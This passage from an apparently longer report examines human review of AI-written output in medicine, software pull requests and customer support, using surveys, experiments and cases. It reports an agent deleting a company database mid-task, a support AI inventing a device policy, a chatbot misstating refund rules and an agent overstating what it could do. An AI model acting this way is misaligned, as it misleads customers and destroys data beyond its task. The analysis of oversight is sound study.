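But the exemption applies however poor the review was. The law sets no minimum reading time or catch rate, so the easiest way to qualify is to skim the draft and approve it. Biro's physicians, who missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, would presumably have met the condition. The clinic also has some reason to avoid giving notice. In a survey of 1,455 people that Hu and colleagues describe, satisfaction with a reply fell slightly when respondents learned that AI had been involved.

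A nominal review can leave the patient worse off than no review. Patients who know that a machine wrote a message might question odd advice or call the clinic. Without a notice saying so, they will probably assume that the doctor wrote it, so an error the doctor missed is less likely to be caught. Fear of a malpractice claim makes doctors more careful, but only where someone could trace the harm back to the message.

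The Dutch hospital's software requires clinicians to open a draft as a reply before sending it. This is meant to ensure a proper review, but clinicians can open a draft without reading it. The hospital's logs record how long each step takes, and a regulator could use similar records to find clinicians who approve long messages within two seconds. Finding out whether a doctor who spends a full minute on each message catches the dangerous ones would require planting errors in the drafts.

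## Review of AI-written code

Long before AI, programmers held each other's changes for review, and coding agents now send theirs through the same process. Code review is the most developed form of delayed review, with tools for seeing exactly what would change, testing it and discussing it before it takes effect.

### How a pull request works

Suppose the shop extends its refund period from 30 days to 45 and asks a coding agent to update the software. The agent works on a branch, a separate copy of the code, while customers keep using the main version. When it has finished, it opens a pull request, which lists the lines it wants to change and explains why. The usual steps are then:

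1. Programs build the changed version and run tests on it, for example to see whether a 40-day-old kettle now qualifies for a refund.
2. Reviewers, who may be people or AI models, comment on particular lines and ask for changes.
3. The agent or the developer in charge of it revises the branch, and the tests run again.
4. Someone merges the branch into the main version.

AI-written code does not affect customers until it is merged, and further safeguards may follow. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta releases new code in stages, monitors it and rolls it back if something goes wrong.

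Delayed review does less harm in software than in a clinic, because most code changes can wait a day, although an urgent security fix can't. But colleagues keep changing the main version while a change awaits review, so an approved change may conflict with it by the time someone merges it. Unless the project requires approval for pull requests, authors can merge their own work without review.

Review covers the code an agent proposes, but not the commands it runs while writing that code. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database did so in the middle of a task, when there was no pull request to review. Undoing a merge restores the old code, but not any data the new code has destroyed.

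### What reviewers at Microsoft say has changed

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at Microsoft, most of whom had heavy review loads, then surveyed 2,590 others in July and August 2026. Respondents who had worked as developers before AI-assisted coding compared their reviewing then and now.

| Compared with before AI-assisted coding | Yes, or more often | No, or less often |
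|---|---|---|
| Keeping up with the volume is harder | 56% | 22% |
| Pull requests are too large | 60% | 13% |
| I feel pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% |
| I review less thoroughly than I would like | 47% | 19% |
| The author can't explain a change | 49% | 26% |
| Code looks right but is subtly wrong | 40% | 26% |
| The description lacks context I need | 20% | 47% |
| Reviewing drains me more | 56% | 24% |

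The rest saw no change or were neutral. Most of the problems reported would lengthen a review queue, because more pull requests arrive, each takes longer to read, and the reviewer has to work out what the author can't explain. One interviewee described trying to coach an AI through the pull request's human author, with "zero responsibility on the authors". Pull request descriptions have improved, however, perhaps because AI writes them when a busy developer would have left them blank.

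Seventy-one percent of reviewers also said they now focus more on larger questions, such as a change's design and purpose, while 14% disagreed. Some interviewees welcomed this shift because AI tools had already dealt with the small errors. Less reassuringly, others no longer had time to read every line.

Respondents made the comparisons from memory, and only 9% of the developers who received the survey answered it. Developers with strong feelings about review may have been more likely to respond, so the exact percentages matter less than the direction, which is clear for volume and thoroughness.

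### Whether AI reviewers lighten the load

In the Microsoft survey, 82% had used AI to help with their code reviews. Most said that it had improved the quality of their reviews (78%, against 4% who said it had made them worse) and that it had made them faster (68%, against 11% who said slower). Yet the developers who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't.

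Developers who use AI reviewers may report more difficulty keeping up with reviews even if the tools help, because those with the longest queues have the most reason to try them. One interviewee built a review agent after realising that reviews could fill eight hours a day. Suppose an overloaded developer rates the difficulty of keeping up at 8 out of 10, adopts an AI reviewer and now rates it at 6, while a less busy colleague without one rates it at 5. The AI has helped, but in a survey taken afterwards its user still reports more difficulty than the colleague.

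AI may also speed up each review but lead teams to produce more code, so the queue stays as long as before. Or the developers could be wrong about the benefit. More than half said that AI comments missed some important issues at least half the time, and 46% worried at least half the time that they had relied on AI and not looked closely enough themselves. To separate these explanations, a company could give AI reviewers to randomly chosen teams and compare waiting times and missed defects with those of other teams.

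Reading AI comments takes time too. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei et al., 2026) examined 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects, up to November 2025. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of those from people. That came to about 14,500 adopted suggestions from each group, but developers had to sort through 88,000 suggestions from AI reviewers, compared with about 26,000 from people. Newer models may do better, and a developer can reject a sensible suggestion for reasons of taste.

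### Which remedies developers favour

Newman and colleagues also asked which changes to working practices had helped most.

| Remedy | Had used it or seen it used | Put it among the two most helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Authors check their own work before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Authors explain what a change is for and why they made it that way | 36% | 26% |
| The team writes down unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
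| Management encourages review | 27% | 16% |
| The system blocks pull requests above a certain size | 18% | 11% |
| The team assigns more people or hours to review | 31% | 11% |

The two columns need comparing because a remedy that few people have tried can't score highly in the last one. Roughly seven in ten of the developers who had experience of authors explaining their changes ranked this practice among their top two remedies, compared with only about one in three for extra people or hours. The low share for extra people or hours is surprising, since a third reviewer sharply shortened the wait in the earlier queue calculations. Perhaps new reviewers don't know the code well enough to help, or the extra hours come from people who are already overstretched.

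In a separate question about AI tools, the favourite was having authors run an AI review before they ask for human review, which 69% had used or seen. This practice makes sense in the rework model, where errors that reach the reviewer can cause long delays, but it also makes authors deal with the AI's comments, including the useless ones. The survey collected opinions about what helps and didn't measure whether any remedy shortened queues or caught more defects.

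### How people review what agents write

Many pull requests from AI agents show no sign of review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) counted the reviews on 33,596 agent pull requests in popular GitHub projects.

| Review on record | Pull requests | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,621 | 61% |
| By AI agents only | 7,625 | 23% |
| By people and agents | 4,034 | 12% |
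| By people only | 1,316 | 4% |

The mixed group makes up 31% of the 12,975 pull requests with a review, although the paper's text gives 40%. People left a visible trace on only 16% of all pull requests. They may have looked at more, because a maintainer can read and merge a change without writing anything, and the researchers counted pull requests without comments as unreviewed. The researchers also don't report how many of the unreviewed changes were merged, so the 61% is not the share of AI-written code that went into use unread.

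Human-written code often lacks visible human review too. In projects that had pull requests from both agents and humans, people took part in reviewing or discussing 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the human ones, including pull requests with no review in both totals. But about a quarter of human comments on the agents' work were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% on human work. A count of human comments can therefore overstate how much people are evaluating the code.

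Review by an agent isn't necessarily independent either. Zhong and colleagues found 928 conversations in which an agent was the first to comment on agent-written code, and in 94% of them the same agent had written the code.

Zhong and colleagues found that conversations about AI-written code had 11.8% more rounds of comments than those about human-written code, or about 2.0 instead of 1.8. Some of the extra discussion is wasted. In one case, an agent offered to move part of its work into a separate pull request and admitted that it couldn't create one only after the reviewer asked for it.

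Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners for *Plausible Is Not Enough*, and 61.1% said they wanted more evidence before approving AI-written changes. If they still had doubts, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one.

Reviewers may become less strict over time. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests over seven months of 2025. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% of the total, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines also became rarer, while approvals of human-written changes in the same projects fell.

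Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, since reviewers who had only learned to trust the agents would still inspect the code just as closely. But the number of comments is a poor measure of how closely reviewers inspect code. If the agents' code improved, a careful reviewer would find less to criticise, and so would approve more and comment less. The researchers had no measure of code quality over time and acknowledge that they can't rule out this explanation. The median time before a review also rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, which probably reflects longer queues rather than more careful reading.

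### Merge times, reverts and outages

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records from a software company to examine what happens when AI increases the supply of code. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer, and by April 2026 the company had roughly met it. Total pull requests had grown to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times.

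Combining that growth with the shares of pull requests that people reviewed gives a rough picture of how the company coped:

| For every 100 pull requests before the target | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | About 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | About 150 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | About 100 |
| Total | 100 | About 310 |

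The number of commented reviews grew about as fast as the number of reviewers, so each person did about as much visible reviewing as before. Almost all of the additional code was either approved without comment or not reviewed by a human at all. AI reviewers made up for part of the missing human review, and their coverage rose from 19% to 84% of pull requests.

He et al. found that AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merge than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. People wrote about 9% more comments on the AI-written changes, but these changes didn't go through more rounds of revision. The researchers therefore attribute the delay more to overstretched reviewers than to faulty code, though the AI-written changes may have been harder in ways they couldn't measure.

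Lighter review did not cause an obvious jump in defects. Reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) rose about 1.4 times per developer, but pull requests overall rose faster, so the share that were reverts fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Both measures are coarse and would miss undiscovered security holes or code that will be hard to maintain later.

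Meta has gone further by deliberately removing people from some reviews. Code changes per developer rose 51% in a year, mostly because of AI agents, and a shrinking share got a review within 24 hours. Its system RADAR excludes sensitive code, ranks the remaining changes by risk, and has an AI reviewer read most of those that look safe. What happens next depends on the author and the risk:

- Eligible changes written by bots go in after a veto window.
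- Low-risk changes written by people can go in immediately, with a human review afterwards.
- Changes by people that also meet stricter conditions need no human review, even later.

An automated source of AI-written changes may have to go 60 days without causing a production incident (a failure in the live service) before RADAR merges its work. Some sources also have daily limits.

RADAR has merged more than 331,000 changes. Adams and colleagues report that the changes it reviewed were reverted at a third of the rate of other changes and led to production incidents at one fiftieth of the rate. The median review time for these changes was 35% shorter than for changes that people reviewed.

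The incident figure is weaker evidence for automatic review than it sounds, because RADAR chooses changes that are already unlikely to cause incidents. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the risk model flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% would then cause incidents at about one thirteenth the rate of the flagged changes, whoever reviewed them. Meta also relaxed its risk threshold for some changes from the safest 25% to the safest 50%. The paper says this did no harm, but it gives only overall incident and revert rates, without separate figures for before and after.

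A fair test would randomly assign some eligible changes to a human reviewer. If people normally had to revert 1% of such changes, just under 5,000 in each group would probably be enough to detect a halving of that rate. RADAR has reviewed as many as 25,000 changes in a day, so Meta could run this test quickly. A trial that measured outages would need to be much larger because outages are rarer. Until someone runs a randomized trial, the evidence shows that companies can skip human review of selected changes without an obvious disaster, but not how many defects human reviewers would have caught.

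### Whether a person must approve every change

Organisations differ on whether humans should review AI-written code. According to Newman and colleagues, the software company StrongDM instructs its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans", and OpenAI has also built an agent-driven process with little or no human involvement. They contrast these companies with OWASP, which publishes software security guidance, and Debian, which makes a free operating system. Both organisations' guidelines require human review of every pull request, for security and so that someone takes responsibility.

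*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis of the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub, which found AI policies in only 118. Of these, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions and 74% required human involvement. That requirement can include the author understanding the code as well as a second person approving it.

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues against mandatory human review. It claims that agents can now find defects, enforce standards and explain changes more cheaply than people, and that human reviewers can't keep pace with AI-written code. Under pressure, reviewers approve whatever looks plausible and passes its tests, so in Monperrus's view the requirement slows the work without making it much safer. Monperrus proposes that an independent agent review each routine change and call in a person when it is unsure or the risk is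 high.

The silent approvals at He's company support the complaint about human review, but they don't show that agents review any better. Showing that would require giving people and agents the same defects and comparing how many each catches. Monperrus relies partly on agents' high scores at fixing known bugs in real projects, but an agent that can fix a reported bug may still miss one that nobody has noticed. Monperrus also accepts that a model may miss the kinds of errors it makes itself, and suggests requiring several different models to agree before a change goes in, which is a much stronger check than an agent commenting on its own work.

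Reviewing code also teaches people how the system works. One Microsoft interviewee was reluctant to hand reviews to an agent because reviews were the main way of keeping up with changes to the product. In the survey, 62% said reviews had already become less useful for mentoring. Monperrus suggests working in pairs and formal mentoring as replacements, but these take up some of the time saved by dropping review.

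The two sides disagree less about risky changes than about routine work. Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new kinds of design, and regulated code for which a named person is legally accountable. For routine work, the right rule may depend on who submits the code and how easily the project can undo a mistake. Meta can limit its own bots and roll back a faulty change to its own servers. An open-source project can't control how many pull requests strangers' agents send, and once users have installed a faulty release, the project can publish a correction but can't make them install it.

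## Customer support

Customers who contact support often want an answer within minutes, so holding a reply for review is more disruptive than holding a pull request. Companies use AI for support in several ways, which differ in who can stop a wrong reply before the customer reads it.

| Arrangement | Who can stop a wrong reply | What the customer waits for |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot answers directly | At most an automatic check | Almost nothing |
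| An AI suggests replies to a human agent during a live chat | The agent, who can send, edit or ignore each suggestion | A free agent, then a few seconds per message |
| An AI drafts an email and an employee approves it | The employee | Minutes to days |
| An AI writes and sends the email | At most an automatic check | However long the company chooses |

A reviewer checks suggested replies before they are sent, while the customer is still in the conversation. Email drafts work like the drafted medical replies, and the reviewer has more time.

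### Air Canada's chatbot and the refund rule

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It linked to a page with the actual rule, which excluded claims made after travel. Moffatt bought a ticket for the next day and a return ticket five days later, then applied for the refund. Air Canada admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides couldn't agree on a payment.

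In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, and that a customer has no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

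Later review would have had to be fast, because the outbound flight left the day after the chat. An employee who read the conversation the next afternoon would probably have been too late to help with that ticket, but might have warned Moffatt in time to request the reduced fare for the return flight, which accounted for about half of the loss.

The decision doesn't explain how the chatbot worked. If it used a fixed script, as many chatbots did in 2022, one person could have corrected the script once for every later customer. A language model writes a new answer each time, so checking one answer doesn't guarantee that the next will be correct.

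### Cursor's invented policy

In April 2025, users of Cursor, the coding tool from the PocketOS case, found that switching between devices logged them out. One of them emailed support and got a reply from "Sam" saying that Cursor was designed to work with one device per subscription as a security feature, eWeek reported. There was no such policy. An AI system had written the email with no human involved, according to Fortune, and a wave of cancellations followed.

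People generally accept that an email may take hours, so Cursor could have had someone read the reply from Sam, its AI support agent, before sending it. According to *Company apologizes after AI support agent invents policy that causes user uproar* (2025), the reply came quickly and the user didn't suspect that Sam was a machine. Without human review, a delay would only have delivered the false policy later.

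This error should also have been fairly easy for a reviewer to catch, because Sam's email stated the false policy outright. An employee who knew the product would only have had to ask whether the policy existed. The danger in the medical drafts, by contrast, often came from something they left out.

Both cases became known because the customers complained publicly or went to a tribunal. They show what can go wrong, but not how often.

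### Suggestions that a human agent can ignore

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), the best-known study of AI in customer support, examined 3 million chats by 5,172 agents who gave technical support for a large business software company. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines. Of these agents, 1,636 got access to an assistant built on GPT-3 that suggested replies and linked to technical documents. They got it at different times, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, so the researchers could compare each agent's change in performance with that of colleagues who didn't have it yet.

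Access to the AI assistant raised the number of issues an agent resolved per hour by 15%, from about 2.0 to 2.3. The least skilled agents improved the most, by 30%, and agents with two months' experience who had the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The most skilled agents became only a little faster, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly. Managers chose who got access first, which could have biased the results, but a small randomised pilot produced similar results.

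Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that wrong replies are less likely when a human agent has the final say. That is plausible, but their main results concern productivity and customers' reactions, not how many wrong suggestions the agents stopped. The share of issues resolved stayed at roughly 82% and customer satisfaction barely changed, so agents evidently weren't passing on bad advice on a large scale. But an invented policy in one chat out of 500 would hardly affect either figure.

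### How well agents filter the suggestions

An experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba provides a rough measure of this filtering. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 5,940 fairly new support agents in early 2024. About half, chosen at random, got an AI assistant that suggested a diagnosis and a solution. Access shortened chats by 1.1% and raised ratings by 0.04 points out of five. It did not change how likely customers were to come back with the same issue within three days.

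The researchers also compared the issue each suggestion addressed with the issue the agent recorded at the end of the chat. Agents used the suggestion in 22.8% of chats where the two matched and 19.1% where they didn't, so they ignored mismatched suggestions only slightly more often than matching ones (81% versus 77%). These figures imply that mismatched suggestions made up about 35% of all suggestions and about 31% of those that agents used.

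The agents were probably better at filtering than this. The researchers sorted suggestions by keyword and counted as mismatches any they couldn't classify, along with many generic ones, such as an offer of help. Agents could also correct a suggestion before sending it, though they made no changes to about four out of five of the suggestions they used. Where the researchers could time the decision, it took six to eight seconds on average.

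As in the American study, the best agents seemed to do worse with the assistant. Their ratings fell by an estimated 0.28 points, while the lowest-rated agents' ratings rose by 0.81. Ni and colleagues suggest that the assistant led the best agents to spend more time in other chats and reply more slowly. Both rating changes may be partly regression to the mean, since people selected for unusually high or low ratings in one month tend to be closer to average in the next. This is a real concern because the estimate for each group is close to the simple before-and-after change among agents who had the assistant.

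### When an AI answers and a person supervises

In August 2024, Alibaba tested an AI that talked to customers directly. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers 647 workers, 302 of whom supervised the AI on standardised problems while handling their other chats by hand. A supervisor could take over at any time, and a program called one in if the problem was beyond the AI's abilities or the customer seemed frustrated. Workers supervised the chats live but did not approve the AI's messages before they were sent.

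On the standardised problems, chats became 16.8% shorter but ratings fell by 0.41 points out of five. Customers were about as likely as before to contact the company again about the same issue within seven days. Ratings for the supervisors' other chats rose by 0.09 points, apparently because the AI had freed some of their attention.

The researchers then matched each of the AI's chats with a similar one that a person had handled from the start.

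| How the AI's chat went | Share of chats | Length | Rating | Repeat contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI finished alone | 35.0% | 64.6% shorter | 0.86 lower | No clear change |
| The program called a person for a technical problem | 44.1% | 19.1% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| The supervisor stepped in unprompted | 12.3% | 9.5% longer | 0.52 lower | Perhaps 3 points lower |
| The program called a person because of frustration | 8.6% | 40.8% longer | 0.93 lower | 6 points higher |

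A person had to take over in 65% of the chats, although a newer model would probably need less help. Supervisors rescued the technical cases, though this took some extra time. They did badly with customers who were already frustrated, replying more slowly, writing less and proposing fewer solutions. Wang and colleagues think the supervisors saw little hope of saving a conversation that had gone wrong, and recommend stepping in earlier.

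The last row probably overstates the harm of a late takeover. The customers in those chats had become frustrated, but they are compared with a mixed group, because nobody can tell which people in the human-handled chats would have lost patience with an AI. Pay may also have played a part, since Alibaba adjusted workers' pay for quality on ordinary chats but seems to have paid for the standardised chats by volume alone.

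Noticing frustration early is hard for software. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes an AI that questions distressed customers and routes them to the right team. It handed over more than 90% of the customers who needed a person (recall), and more than 90% of its handovers were justified (precision). But an automated judge of the conversations agreed with human raters only about 60% of the time on qualities such as empathy and frustration.

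Other systems hand the conversation to a human agent when the AI has low confidence in its answer. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system for 100 million users. This rule wouldn't keep an invented policy from reaching a customer if the AI had high confidence in it.

### What waiting costs the customer

A chatbot can serve every customer immediately, but those it can't help have spent time on it and still need a person. *Customer Service Operations* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which the chatbot makes a limited number of attempts and then transfers the customer to an expert "cold", with no personal handover.

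Suppose that a customer spends *b* minutes with the chatbot, that it resolves a share *s* of cases, and that waiting for and talking to a person takes *W* minutes. Trying the chatbot first takes *b* + (1 − *s*) × *W* minutes on average, so it saves time if

*b* < *s* × *W*

If *b* is 3 minutes and *W* is 20, the chatbot saves time on average once it resolves more than 15% of cases. If it resolves 35%, as Alibaba's did, the average falls from 20 minutes to 16. But the other 65% of customers now need 23 minutes, and they probably include those with the most unusual problems. The human queue may also get shorter, which would reduce *W* for everyone.

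This calculation counts a confident false answer as a success, and the usual measure of repeat contacts can too. Moffatt applied for the refund six days after the chat, so the three-day window in Ni's experiment would have missed that contact, although the seven-day window in Wang's could have caught it.

How long customers will wait also depends on what they need. A customer asking for a kettle refund can wait a day, but Moffatt was about to book a flight for the next day, so a reviewed email two days later would have been useless.

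Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, began recruiting human support staff again in 2025. Its chief executive acknowledged that the company had gone too far in relying on a chatbot to cut costs. Bussewitz (2026), who reports this in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants*, adds that it is hard to know how common such reversals are. Klarna's reversal is evidence that customers need people to talk to, but recruiting those people is different from having them review the chatbot's answers.

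### Removing the final confirmation

An experiment at the technology company T-Tech comes closest to comparing reviewed with unreviewed work. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI that operates the company's support software and writes to customers. Another model estimates how likely a human operator would be to accept each important action. If the likelihood is high enough, the system takes the action. Otherwise, it asks the operator.

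For a week, the company compared two versions of this system, with about 17,000 customers in each group. One version required an operator to confirm the final step of every case, and the other could finish by itself. Removing the confirmation cut operators' time per customer from 188 seconds to 150, a fall of 20%, although the paper reports 25%. Operators who graded the results without knowing which version had produced them found no significant difference in correctness.

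This is encouraging for automation, but only for the actions tested. T-Tech restricted the system to low-risk steps, and the other model still checked the important ones. The paper is also unclear about whether messages went out without approval. Its description of the automated stage allows this, but its ethics statement says that sending messages requires explicit human approval. This matters because operators using an earlier version accepted 87% of suggested button clicks but only 51% of suggested messages. Of the rejected actions, 37% reflected operators' preferences or optional steps rather than errors.

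An average score is also a poor way to detect rare, serious mistakes. The graders used a scale from 0 to 100, so if removing the confirmation had turned one perfect result in every 1,000 into a complete failure, the average would have fallen by only 0.1 points.

A 38-second confirmation is worthwhile if it prevents costly mistakes often enough. Suppose an operator's time costs 50p a minute, a mistake costs the shop £80 and operators catch half of the mistakes. The confirmation then costs about 32p per customer and saves money overall if more than about one case in 125 contains a mistake.

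### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compared AI-written replies sent immediately with AI-written replies sent after human review to count how many false statements reached customers. The studies of suggested replies compared agents who had an AI with agents who didn't. Alibaba's later experiment compared a supervised AI with people working alone, and T-Tech removed one confirmation step from a system with other safeguards. The experiments also don't show whether an employee with an hour to check an email catches more errors than an agent who decides in seven seconds during a chat.

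A company could test at fairly low cost whether review reduces false statements by randomly assigning AI-written emails to go out at once or after an employee's review, then having independent graders check each sent email against the company's real policies. If 2% of the drafts contained a false statement and reviewers stopped half of those, about 2,300 emails in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The shop, with 1,000 replies a day, could collect them in five days. A third group, delayed just as long but not reviewed, would show how much the delay itself annoyed customers.
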